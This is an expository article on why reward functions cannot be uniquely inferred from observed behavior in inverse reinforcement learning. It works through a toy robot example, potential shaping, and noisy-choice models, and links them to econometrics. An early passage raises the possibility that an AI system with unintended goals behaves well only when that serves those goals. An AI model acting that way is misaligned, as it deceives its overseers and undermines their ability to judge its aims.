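# Non-identifiability of reward functions from observed behavior

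## Rewards, policies and claims about goals

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers an agent's reward function, a numerical scoring of what happens, from the agent's behavior. The agent might be a driver, a shopper or a robot. The reward function is identifiable if the data single out one candidate, and non-identifiable if several candidates would fit equally well however much data the observer collected. Non-identifiability is the usual case. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can often have different reasons for the same behavior, and that on the face of it there is little cause to expect this ambiguity to go away.

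People now want to make such inferences about AI systems but have no settled method. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, treat inverse reinforcement learning as a direct instance of the general problem of attributing goals, and they doubt that watching behavior is enough. An agent that keeps failing at a task may lack the ability rather than the goal. A system with goals its developers did not intend could also behave well whenever good behavior served those goals. In their experiments, a language model moved through a grid toward a target, and some grids contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward it. Arghal and colleagues call the key a distractor, but the model could also be described as pursuing the key to a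 small degree, and its moves alone would not settle which description is right.

### From reward to policy

Nearly all of this work models an agent and its surroundings as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some *state*, a description of its situation, and takes an *action*. The *dynamics* are the probabilities that each action in each state leads to each next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

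An example small enough to check by hand has three states. A robot begins at a start state and can go left to a workbench or right to a cupboard. Both moves always succeed. At either destination, the only available action is to stay.

A *policy* gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The probability of action a in state s is usually written π(a | s). The robot has a real choice only at the start, so a single number, the probability p of going left, describes its policy.

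A *reward function* R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each step, which consists of a state, an action and the next state. For the robot, let R be 1 for arriving at the workbench and 0 for every other step, including steps where the robot stays there. Some papers let the reward depend only on the state, or on the state and the action. Skalse and Abate explain that leaving out the next state loses no generality while the dynamics stay fixed, since one can replace R(s, a, s′) by its average over the possible next states. The replacement stops being equivalent once the dynamics change.

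Rewards that come later usually count for less. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, and the *return* is the discounted sum

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The robot's discount factor is 0.9. Going left has a return of 1 + 0 + 0 + … = 1, and going right has a return of 0. Discounting doesn't change either return because the only nonzero reward comes on the first step. If the robot instead received a reward of 1 for every step that ended at the workbench, the return for going left would be 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

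Policies and dynamics can both involve chance, so we compare policies by their *expected return* J(π), the average return under policy π. For the robot, J(π) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. The *policy ordering* ranks all policies by expected return, which here means by how often they go left. An *optimal* policy takes only the best available actions in every state, where a best action is one with the highest expected return if the agent acts as well as possible from then on. Skalse and Abate point out that a policy can reach the highest possible J without being optimal in this sense, because it may choose worse actions in states it never visits.

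Ordinary reinforcement learning means finding a good policy for a given reward. It works well for chess, where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, but much less well for cleaning a table, where nobody knows exactly which rewards to assign.

### From policy to reward

The inverse problem is to find the reward given the policy. The observer usually also knows the dynamics and the discount factor. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) describes the typical data as a log of states, actions and next states, without rewards. For instance, a health economist sees which treatments physicians choose and has to infer the trade-off between risk and benefit behind those choices.

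The idea is older than machine learning. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choice and dropping mental states from the theory, an approach that became known as revealed preference. On that definition there would be little left to identify, since the pattern of choice would be the preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, economists have largely not followed him, and a psychological reading of preference seems to prevail today. Separately, in control theory, Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether one can recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function by observing optimal control. In 1978 the economist Thomas Sargent studied a dynamic version of the problem with data on labor demand.

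In machine learning, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) noted that inferring a reward function from behavior is an ill-posed problem, meaning that the data do not determine the answer. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), the founding paper on the subject, characterized the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. It found that the set is large and called this degeneracy. As a remedy, it proposed a heuristic that chooses, among the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. The data do not show that the chosen reward is the agent's own. Econometricians faced the same problem in dynamic discrete choice, the study of repeated decisions such as when to replace a car. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat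 and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields and lists identification among the foundational difficulties they share.

Once the policy is known, imitation doesn't require the reward. Skalse and Abate point out that a reward inferred in order to copy a demonstrator need not match the demonstrator's real aims, so long as it helps the copying. Predicting behavior under new conditions is harder. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world and has seldom changed the tax much. A summary of how Danes bought cars in the past is therefore a poor guide to what they would do after a large tax cut. Economists instead estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to compute what the same people would do under other rates. If they had chosen the wrong preferences, but ones that fit the past purchases equally well, the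 forecast could have been wrong without any sign of it in the data.

### Two gaps

A finite set of observations does not determine an agent's full policy, and the full policy does not determine the agent's goal. Ng and Russell already separated these two problems. Two of their three algorithms start from a completely known policy, and the third starts from a finite set of observed trajectories, which they describe as the more realistic case.

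Given enough time, an observer can learn an agent's policy by counting its actions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, estimate the probability of an action in a state as the fraction of visits to that state on which the agent took the action. If the agent visits every state infinitely often, this fraction converges to the true probability, and the dynamics can be estimated in the same way. Suppose the robot made 100 trips, with someone carrying it back to the start each time, and went left on 97 of them. The estimate of p is 0.97, give or take about 0.02, and more trips would make it more precise.

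The condition about visits matters because an agent that always takes its single best action may never enter large parts of its world, and passive observation cannot show what it would do there. Cao and colleagues avoid this problem by studying agents that take every action with some positive probability, in environments where some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. With language models, it is also hard to measure how variable the agent's choices are. Arghal and colleagues ran their agent ten times on each grid and counted its moves. Reading off the probabilities that the model assigns to each move would have been easier, but once the model has reasoned its way to a decision, the chosen move's probability is close to 1, so these probabilities are a poor measure of that variability.

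Observing more behavior does not close the gap between policy and goal. Cao and colleagues find that even perfect knowledge of the optimal policy does not fully determine the reward. Under the non-identifiability theorems, several goals remain possible when the observer knows the entire policy, in every state and to any precision. A finite log of behavior provides less information than the theorems assume, so a larger dataset or a better estimator cannot get around them.

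### When behavior determines a claim about goals

A *behavioral specification* is a requirement whose truth depends only on the policy, for example "The robot never goes from the start to the cupboard." Anybody who knows the policy can check it, and two robots with the same policy either both meet it or both fail it, whatever happens inside them. The claim that the robot does not pursue the goal of getting into the cupboard, however, appears to be about the reward function. Seeing the robot go left settles this claim only if the claim has the same truth value under every reward function that would send the robot left.

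Skalse and Abate's framework makes the condition exact. A *planner* (their term is "behavioural model") is a map f from reward functions to policies, where f(R) is the policy an agent with reward R would follow. For now, suppose that the observer knows the planner, and in particular knows that the robot acts optimally. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ belong to the same class exactly when f(R₁) = f(R₂), so the classes partition the set of all rewards. From the observed policy, the observer can determine which class contains the true reward, but cannot distinguish among the rewards in that class, which are the ones *compatible* with the policy.

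Let g be any question about a reward. The data determine the answer if it is the same for all rewards in each class, that is, if g(R₁) = g(R₂) whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂). Skalse and Abate use this condition to decide how much ambiguity an application can tolerate. Someone who wants a reward only to compute an optimal policy can tolerate a lot, since any reward with the right optimal policies will do. A claim about goals is the special case in which the answer to g is either true or false. An observed policy *determines* the claim if the claim has the same truth value for every reward compatible with that policy. For behavior to determine the claim whatever the policy is, the truth value must be constant within every class.

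Four rewards for the robot show how the test works. Each pays only on arrival, and the first row is R.

| Pays at workbench | Pays at cupboard | Optimal action | "Left is worth more than right" | "The cupboard pays nothing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | left | true | true |
| 1 | 0.5 | left | true | false |
| 0 | 1 | right | false | false |
| 0 | 0 | either | false | true |

The top two rewards both send the robot left, so they are in the same class. Left is worth more than right under every reward in this class, because an optimal robot goes left exactly when left is worth more. Behavior therefore determines this claim. It doesn't determine whether the cupboard gives zero reward, because that is true under one of the top two rewards and false under the other. Someone who says that the robot does not pursue X could mean either claim.

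In the bottom row, there are no rewards anywhere, so both actions are optimal and an optimal robot could go left every time out of habit. For ties like this, Skalse and Abate consider only which actions an optimal policy takes, not how often it takes each, because they argue that the exact split would not normally carry information about the reward. If we also assume that the agent takes every optimal action at least sometimes, we can rule out the all-zero reward for a robot that never goes right. Without that assumption, the all-zero reward is compatible with always going left, so the classes overlap and we can conclude at most that left is worth at least as much as right. Ignoring the split is reasonable, but it can discard interesting information. In another of Arghal and colleagues' grids, two paths to the target were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up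 the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues interpret this figure as a bias toward the key, but an observer who ignored how ties split would discard it.

Further analysis of the same behavior does not resolve the ambiguity. Skalse and Abate prove a lemma that anything computed from an object leaves the reward at least as ambiguous as the object itself does. An agent's success rate is a function of its policy and the environment's dynamics, and so is the verdict of a classifier that is given only the agent's actions. Neither can distinguish two rewards that yield the same policy. Tests in a different environment might, since the agent may follow a different policy there.

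Conversely, if a claim about goals has the same truth value for every reward function within each class, the policy alone determines whether it is true, so the claim is equivalent to a behavioral specification. For example, if a robot acts optimally and takes every optimal action at least sometimes, "left is worth more than right" is true exactly when the robot always goes left.

Whether behavior determines a claim depends on which explanations the observer allows. The table held the planner fixed. An observer who is unsure how well the robot plans has to consider pairs of a planner and a reward, and more of these will fit the trip to the workbench. Allowing more explanations can make a determined claim undetermined, but never the reverse, because a claim with the same truth value across a set of explanations has that value across every subset. With fewer explanations, behavior may determine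 more claims, but the reasons for ruling explanations out have to come from outside the behavior, since every remaining explanation already fits it perfectly.

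## Different rewards that make the same policy optimal

In the simplest version of the inverse problem, which Ng and Russell started from in 2000, the observer knows the agent's whole policy, the dynamics and the discount factor, and knows that the policy is optimal. Dropping the assumption of optimality only adds possible explanations of the behavior, so any ambiguity in this version remains in the harder ones.

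### The rewards that fit a policy

Ng and Russell first considered rewards that depend only on the state. Such a reward is a list R with one number per state, and the agent receives R(s) on each step that it takes from state s. Label the actions so that the observed policy takes action a₁ in every state. For each action a, let P_a be the matrix whose entry in row s and column s′ is the probability that a leads from s to s′. The observed policy is optimal exactly when

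(P_a₁ − P_a) (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every other action a,

where I is the identity matrix and the inequality has to hold in every row, meaning in every state.

The expression is easiest to understand from right to left. The inverse matrix equals the sum I + γP_a₁ + γ²P_a₁² + …, so its entry for s and s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by an agent that starts in s and follows the observed policy. Multiplying it by R gives the value of each state, which is the expected return from that state under the policy. Multiplying those values by P_a₁ gives the expected value of the next state if the agent follows the policy, and multiplying them by P_a gives the expected value if it takes action a. The difference shows whether the agent would gain by taking a once and then returning to its policy. The reward for the current state drops out because the agent receives it whichever action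 it takes. A policy is optimal exactly when no such single departure gains anything, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, derives the inequality from this fact.

For the robot, let r_S, r_W and r_C be the rewards for steps from the start, the workbench and the cupboard. A robot that stays at the workbench forever collects 10 r_W, and one that stays in the cupboard forever collects 10 r_C, so the inequality at the start is 10 r_W − 10 r_C ≥ 0. In the other two states the robot has no choice, so the inequality is 0 ≥ 0. The robot's choice to go left therefore implies only that r_W ≥ r_C. The value of r_S can be anything, and half of all state-only rewards satisfy the condition.

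The zero reward makes every policy optimal in every environment, because all policies then earn the same return. A reward with the same value in every state also makes every policy optimal. If two rewards make a policy optimal, so does their sum, and so does any positive multiple of either. Knowing the policy is therefore never enough to identify a single nonzero reward.

To choose one, Ng and Russell maximized

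Σ_s (loss in s from the best alternative to a₁) − λ Σ_s |R(s)|

over the rewards that satisfy the inequality, with a cap on the size of each R(s). The loss in the first sum is the smallest entry for state s, across the alternative actions, in the left side of the inequality. Maximizing it favors rewards under which a departure from the policy would be costly, and this is the margin part of the heuristic. The second sum penalizes large rewards and tends to set many of them to exactly zero, on the view that a sparse reward is a simpler one. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. Without the cap, the margin could grow forever just by multiplying R by larger and larger numbers.

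With a cap of 1, we maximize 10(r_W − r_C) − λ(|r_S| + |r_W| + |r_C|) for the robot. If λ is below 10, the solution is r_W = 1, r_C = −1 and r_S = 0, so the robot dislikes the cupboard as much as it likes the workbench. If λ is above 10, all three rewards are zero, so the robot wants nothing. The robot went left in both cases, and only the analyst's choice of λ differed. Most people would perhaps guess that the robot likes the workbench and is neutral about the cupboard, which is a solution only when λ is exactly 10, where it ties with many others.

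The choice is therefore a convention. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science, describes the margin as one of several secondary objectives that researchers have imposed to get a unique answer, and the choice has varied between studies to suit the application. This is acceptable for someone who only wants to imitate the agent, but anyone who wants to know what the agent is pursuing will get an answer that depends partly on the convention.

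### A reward that copies the policy

If the reward can depend on the action as well as the state, it can be chosen to reward whatever the agent does. For any policy that picks one action in each state, we can set the reward to 1 for that action and 0 for all others. No step can give a reward above 1, so following the policy gives the highest possible return, which is 10 at the robot's discount factor. Any other action lowers the return, so the policy is the only optimal one.

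The construction works for every such policy in every environment, so we learn nothing about an agent from the fact that it is optimal for some reward, unless the reward is restricted. Skalse and Abate use a more general form of the construction in one of their proofs: for any choice of one or more actions in each state, some reward makes exactly those actions optimal. For the robot, the copying reward gives 1 for going left and 1 for every step of staying put. A robot whose steering has jammed to the left also maximizes this reward.

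Unlike the zero reward, the copying reward is still possible if we assume that the agent takes every optimal action at least sometimes. Preferring rewards with wide margins doesn't rule it out either, because departing from the policy once, in any state, loses exactly 1. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state does limit it. If two doors led from the start to the workbench, a state-only reward could not make the robot prefer one door, since both lead to the same place. But an agent may care which door it uses, and assuming a state-only reward rules that out.

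It may well be true that nobody wants to do whatever they happen to do, and that the copying reward is a trick. But this is a judgment about which rewards are plausible, and the agent's behavior is no evidence for it. The objection is also weaker in the robot's case, because the copying reward and the reward for reaching the workbench are the same reward in a sense that comes from a different line of research.

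### Potential shaping

Engineers who train agents by reinforcement learning often add extra rewards to guide the learner, a practice known as reward shaping. Sometimes the learner ends up pursuing the extras instead of the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extras are safe. Their answer was to assign a number Φ(s), a *potential*, to each state and to use

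R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

At each step, the reward changes by the discounted potential of the state the agent enters minus the potential of the state it leaves. The potentials can be any numbers.

To see why this is safe, add up the extras along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, discounting as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

In the discounted sum of the shaping terms, γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, as does γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. After T steps only −Φ(s₀) and γᵀΦ(s_T) are left. With finitely many states the potentials are bounded, so γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, and the new return is the old return minus Φ(s₀). Every policy loses the same amount from a given state, so the actions that were best there are still best. The argument doesn't depend on the dynamics, so it holds in any environment, provided that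 the shaping uses the agent's discount factor.

In the robot example, suppose the cupboard has a potential of 10 and the other two states have a potential of 0. Going left still gives a reward of 1. Going right now gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Each later step in the cupboard gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and the discounted total of those steps is −(0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −9. Going right is therefore worth 9 − 9 = 0, as before, and going left is worth 1. The original reward for entering the cupboard was 0, but the new one is nine times the reward for reaching the workbench, and the robot stays away only because of the negative rewards that would follow. With a potential of 1,000, the reward would be 900 for entering and −100 for each later step.

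Another potential, 1 at the start and 0 in the other states, removes the reward for reaching the workbench. Going left now gives a reward of 1 − 1 = 0, going right gives −1, and staying anywhere gives 0. With these rewards, the robot goes to the workbench only to avoid the cupboard. So a rational agent's behavior does not determine whether it is seeking one thing or avoiding the other.

The copying reward is also a shaped version of R, with a potential of −9 at the start and −10 at the other two states. Adding a constant to every step is potential shaping too, since a potential of −10 everywhere adds 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 to each step. We therefore cannot tell from an agent's behavior whether its life is rewarding or unpleasant overall.

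If the process can end, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, require the potential to be zero at terminal states, after which the agent earns nothing more. The cupboard example shows why. If the robot's trip ended as soon as it entered the cupboard, it would collect the 9 without the later deductions, so it would go right.

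Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, potential shaping is the only change guaranteed to keep the same policies optimal without further assumptions about the environment. A bonus of 2 for entering the cupboard, with no penalty afterwards, would send the robot right. They traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses of this kind, which do not come from a potential. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens the converse by showing that potential shaping remains the only safe addition even with certain kinds of partial knowledge about the dynamics. It also compares shaping to gauge transformations in physics, which change the description of a system without changing anything measurable. For example, adding the same constant to every voltage in a circuit has no effect, because only differences in voltage matter.

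### Moving reward between next states

Potential shaping preserves the optimal policy in every environment. Other changes to the reward preserve it only under particular dynamics, and they add to the ambiguity for an observer who watches the agent in only one environment.

Skalse and colleagues define one such change, which they call *S′-redistribution*. Two rewards differ by it if, for every state and action, they have the same average over the possible next states:

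Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) R₁(s, a, s′) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) R₂(s, a, s′).

Under fixed dynamics only these averages matter, so redistribution leaves the expected return of every policy exactly as it was.

Suppose the floor is slippery, and a robot that sets off to the left reaches the workbench with probability 0.8 and slides into the cupboard with probability 0.2. The original reward gives 1 for reaching the workbench, so going left has an expected reward of 0.8. Another reward gives nothing for reaching the workbench and 4 for sliding into the cupboard by accident, so going left has the same expected reward, 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. Robots optimizing these two rewards behave identically, even though the second is rewarded only for slipping.

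Rewards for steps that never happen can also be changed freely. On the original dry floor, a robot that goes left always reaches the workbench, so the reward for going left and landing in the cupboard could be a million or minus a million with no effect on its policy. Skalse and colleagues note that this freedom disappears when rewards depend only on the state and action. Otherwise, it becomes a serious problem as soon as the floor gets wet, because steps that used to be impossible can then happen and their rewards can affect the policy.

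It is possible to count how much the two kinds of change leave open. The robot has four combinations of state and action: going left, going right, staying at the workbench and staying in the cupboard. With three possible next states for each, a reward function has twelve numbers. Redistribution makes all but the four averages irrelevant. Shaping has three potentials to play with, which leaves a single number, the *gap* between what going left is worth and what going right is worth:

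gap = (reward for going left + 9 × reward per step at the workbench) − (reward for going right + 9 × reward per step in the cupboard).

Skalse and Abate show that with N states and k actions, the rewards that differ from a given one by shaping and redistribution form a space of Nk(N − 1) + N dimensions, out of N²k in all. With 100 states and 4 actions, that is 39,700 of 40,000 dimensions, which leaves only 300 that could affect the choice of policy.

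The optimal policy doesn't reveal those 300 either. An observer who sees a robot always go left learns that the gap isn't negative, but not how big it is. An agent that chose noisily would reveal more about the gap's size. All six rewards in the table make going left optimal for the robot.

| Reward | Go left | Each step at workbench | Go right | Each step in cupboard | Left is worth | Right is worth |
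|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: pays on reaching the workbench | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Potential of 10 at the cupboard | 1 | 0 | 9 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Potential of 1 at the start | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Copies the policy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Also pays 0.5 on reaching the cupboard | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ng and Russell's choice, λ below 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 9 | −9 |

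The first four rewards have a gap of 1 and are shaped versions of one another. The last two have gaps of 0.5 and 18, so shaping and redistribution cannot turn the original into either of them.

### All the rewards with the same optimal policies

To cover the last two rows as well, Skalse and colleagues define a broader class, the *optimality-preserving transformations*. R₂ comes from R₁ by such a transformation if there is a number ψ(s) for each state such that, for every state s and action a,

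average over s′ of [R₂(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁.

We can build rewards from this definition by choosing any value ψ(s) for each state, then setting the rewards so that each action that was optimal under R₁ yields exactly that value and every other action falls short of it. The shortfall can be any positive amount and can differ between actions. For the robot, with values of 1 at the start and 0 elsewhere, the reward must be 1 for going left and 0 for staying, and it can be anything below 1 for going right. A shortfall of 1 gives the original reward, and a shortfall of 0.5 gives the one that also rewards the robot at the cupboard. A value of 10 everywhere and a shortfall of 1 for every action outside the policy give the copying reward.

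Skalse and Abate prove that, for given dynamics and a given discount factor, two rewards have the same optimal policies if and only if they differ by an optimality-preserving transformation. The proof uses the Bellman optimality equation, in which the value of a state (the largest expected return available from it) equals the maximum over actions of the expected sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. Only one set of values satisfies this equation for a given reward. The condition on ψ is this equation for R₂, so ψ must be the optimal values under R₂, and the actions that reach equality must be the optimal actions under R₂. By definition, these are also the optimal actions under R₁. Conversely, if two rewards share their optimal policies, the optimal values under R₂ satisfy the condition on ψ.

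This result concerns the full set of optimal policies, whereas Ng and Russell's inequality concerns one observed policy. That is why the zero reward satisfies the inequality but doesn't differ from the original reward by an optimality-preserving transformation. If the agent takes every optimal action at least sometimes, its policy reveals the full set of optimal policies, and the reward is identifiable up to optimality-preserving transformations. Skalse and Abate show that no other rule for breaking ties is as informative. If an agent never takes one of the optimal actions in some state, another reward that makes that action suboptimal leads to the same policy.

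The result also assumes that the observer has the whole policy. Skalse and colleagues work out what an observer can learn from recorded paths alone. Rewards in places the agent never visits can vary greatly, as long as the rewards for steps leading there compensate. If the cupboard had two shelves, the robot's trips to the workbench wouldn't show which one it prefers, and either shelf could give a reward of 100 per step, as long as the reward for entering the cupboard was below −899.

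### All the rewards with the same policy ordering

Two rewards can have the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently. A stricter condition is that they order all policies the same way. Skalse and Abate prove that this holds if and only if the rewards differ by some combination of potential shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number.

One direction follows from the earlier results. Redistribution leaves all policies' expected returns unchanged, shaping shifts them all by the same amount, and multiplying by a positive number scales them all by the same factor, so none of these changes the order of the policies.

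The converse is harder to prove. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards for all possible steps, where each weight is the discounted number of times the policy takes that step. Because the return is linear in these weights, two rewards can rank all policies alike only if their expected returns satisfy J₁(π) = c J₂(π) + b for some positive c and some b. Multiplying the reward by a constant accounts for c, and a potential on the starting states accounts for b. The remaining step is to find every pair of rewards that give all policies the same expected return. Skalse and Abate count dimensions and find that redistribution and shaping with a potential that averages zero over the starting states together produce every such pair.

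In the robot's world, any two rewards with the same optimal policies also rank all policies the same way. The robot's policy is a single number p, the probability of going left. Its expected return is the value of going right plus p times the gap, which is the value of going left minus the value of going right. If the gap is positive, policies that go left more often rank higher, whatever the gap's size. Skalse and Abate prove that in every case except a single choice between two actions, like this one, some pair of rewards has the same optimal policies but ranks policies differently.

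Suppose the robot has a third possible destination, a window. Two rewards both give 1 for reaching the workbench, but the first gives 0.5 for the cupboard and 0 for the window, while the second gives 0 for the cupboard and 0.5 for the window. A rational robot goes to the workbench under both. But the first reward ranks always going to the cupboard above always going to the window, and the second reverses that ranking. We can't tell from the robot's behavior which reward is right, because the robot never has to choose between the cupboard and the window.

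Skalse and Abate prove the general claim by counting. In a choice among three actions, there are only seven possible sets of optimal actions, because there are seven ways to pick at least one of the three. There are infinitely many policy orderings, so at least one of these sets must go with more than one ordering.

There are infinitely many policy orderings because policies can involve chance. Suppose the workbench is worth 1, the window 0 and the cupboard 0.5. A robot that flips a coin between the workbench and the window does as well, on average, as one that always goes to the cupboard. If the cupboard is worth 0.6, the robot that always goes there does better, although the three destinations still rank in the same order. A policy ordering therefore reflects how much better one outcome is than another. Economists use the same idea when they measure preferences by asking people to choose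 between lotteries.

In a few cases, the optimal policies determine the ordering of all policies. If all three destinations are equally good, all policies tie. If two tie for best, a policy ranks higher the less often it goes to the third. Skalse and Abate regard such cases as marginal, and expect that two rewards with the same optimal policies will often order policies very differently.

This matters when an inferred reward is used to train another agent. A reward with the right optimal policies is enough only if training finds one of them. Skalse and colleagues point out that training algorithms often don't guarantee this, and suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ordering of policies. If a second robot learns from one of the two rewards above but never finds the way to the workbench, it will settle for the cupboard under one reward and the window under the other, even though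 both rewards fit the first robot's behavior perfectly.

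## What noisy choices and changed environments reveal

If the robot sometimes goes right, how often it does so depends on how much worse right is than left. To use that information, an observer needs a model of how these lapses arise.

The most common model is the *Boltzmann-rational* agent, which takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/T). Q is the action's value, the expected return from taking it and then acting optimally. T is the *temperature*, which sets how noisy the choices are. For the robot, left is worth 1 and right is worth 0. At a temperature of 1 it goes left with probability e/(e + 1), or about 73%. At 0.1 it almost never goes right, and at 10 it goes left only 52% of the time.

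To infer the gap between the two values, we run the calculation backwards. The odds p/(1 − p) equal exp(gap/T), so

gap = T × log(p/(1 − p)).

If the temperature is 1 and the robot goes left on 97 of 100 trips, the gap is about 3.5. This estimate is rough, since the gap would be 2.9 if the true probability of going left were 0.95, and 4.6 if it were 0.99. The closer an agent is to perfect, the more trips it takes to measure the gap, and if the agent never errs, the trips give only a lower bound.

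### From action probabilities to rewards

Cao and colleagues solve the general problem for a close relative of the Boltzmann-rational agent, the *entropy-regularized* agent. This agent receives a bonus at every step for being unpredictable. The bonus is λ times the entropy of its choice, −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), which is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and largest when all actions are equally likely. Its best policy is

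π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ),

where V(s) is the value of the state, future bonuses included, and λ works as a temperature. Taking logarithms gives λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). The value Q(s, a) is the immediate reward f(s, a) plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Putting these together,

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

The observer knows everything on the right side of the formula except V. Cao and colleagues prove that V can be replaced with any number v(s) for each state, and the resulting reward still yields exactly the observed policy. If v(s) is the value of each state under the new reward, then each action's value Q(s, a) is λ log π(a | s) + v(s). The agent's value for the state is λ log Σ exp(Q/λ) = v(s) + λ log Σ π(a | s), which equals v(s) because the probabilities add up to 1. So v satisfies the equation that defines the state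 values, and with discounting that equation has only one solution.

For the robot at λ = 1, log π is −0.31 for left, −1.31 for right and 0 for staying. Setting v to 0 everywhere makes the reward equal to these logarithms. Setting v to 1.31 at the start and 0 elsewhere gives the original reward of 1 for left and 0 for right. In both cases, the reward for left is 1 higher than for right. Rawat and Rust call the version with v = 0 the trivial estimator. It is the counterpart, for noisy choices, of the reward that copies the policy, and it too fits any behavior perfectly.

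The arbitrary v is potential shaping again, averaged over next states, and it is the only ambiguity left when the agent's choices are noisy. With n states and k actions, a reward on states and actions has nk numbers. The policy supplies n(k − 1) constraints, which leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state. In the example with 100 states and 4 actions, only 300 numbers could affect the choice of policy, and a noisy agent's policy contains exactly 300 free probabilities.

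For a Boltzmann-rational agent, the only change to the derivation is to divide π(a | s) by the probability of the most likely action in that state. Skalse and Abate prove that for both kinds of agent, two rewards yield the same policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping and redistribution. Since neither affects how a reward ranks policies, the observer learns the whole policy ordering for that environment. An optimal robot's trips could not show whether it preferred the cupboard to the window. A Boltzmann-rational robot at a temperature of 1, with values of 1, 0.5 and 0 for the workbench, cupboard and window, goes to them 51%, 31% and 19% of the time. If it preferred the window to the cupboard, with their values swapped, the last two percentages would swap too.

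An observer who doesn't know the temperature can't tell a large gap with noisy choices from a small gap with careful ones. This doesn't change the ordering, because a wrong temperature only multiplies the inferred reward by a positive number. Other wrong assumptions about the agent's errors can change it. Even the two models here can make different predictions. Suppose the workbench held two identical tools and the robot had to pick one up at every step there, for no reward. A Boltzmann-rational robot would still go left 73% of the time. An entropy-regularized robot would collect a bonus of log 2 at each of those steps, which raises the value of going left to 7.2, so it would go left 99.9% of the time.

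The method can work well within one environment. Rawat and Rust describe a 360-million-parameter model of travelers' route choices that Google fitted to 110 million trips. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. The roads stayed the same, so it didn't matter which of the compatible rewards the model had learned.

Recent work has made the estimates more precise without removing the ambiguity. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study entropy-regularized agents whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. They prove that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Their error measure counts each direction in reward space by how strongly behavior responds to it, so directions that behavior can't reveal count for little or nothing. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues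 (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, use a least-squares rule to select a unique reward. They call it a representative of the class of compatible rewards, and the behavior gives no more reason to think it is the agent's own than any other reward in that class.

### What economists already knew

Econometricians reached the same formulas from a different explanation of noise. In dynamic discrete choice, the agent's choices look noisy because it sees things the observer doesn't, not because it makes errors or prefers to be unpredictable. On each occasion, every action gets a private extra payoff, and the agent takes the best action with those payoffs included. John Rust's 1987 model of when to replace a bus engine works this way. Kang proves that if the private payoffs are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a particular bell-like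 curve, this model and an entropy-regularized one with a matching scale give the same policy and the same distribution over everything an observer could record.

Observed behavior doesn't show why an agent's choices are noisy. A robot that goes right on 27% of its trips may have had a good reason each time, such as needing a part from the cupboard, or it may prefer variety. The fitted reward is the same in both cases.

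Rawat and Rust trace the negative result in economics to work by Hotz and Miller in 1993 and Rust in 1994, several years before machine learning researchers took up the problem. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar gave the standard treatment in 2002. In their framework, two payoff functions that produce the same choice probabilities differ only by a potential on states. Their remedy was the *anchor action*, one action in each state whose reward the analyst takes as known. In the bus example, the anchor is replacing the engine, since the analyst knows what an engine costs.

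One known reward per state is exactly enough to fix the n numbers that the policy leaves open. Suppose the robot's reward is 0 for staying put at either destination and 0 for going right. The formula then gives V = 1.31 at the start and a reward of 1 for going left. If the analyst instead sets the reward for going left to 0, the reward for going right is −1. The choice of anchor alone determines whether the robot appears to like the workbench or dislike the cupboard.

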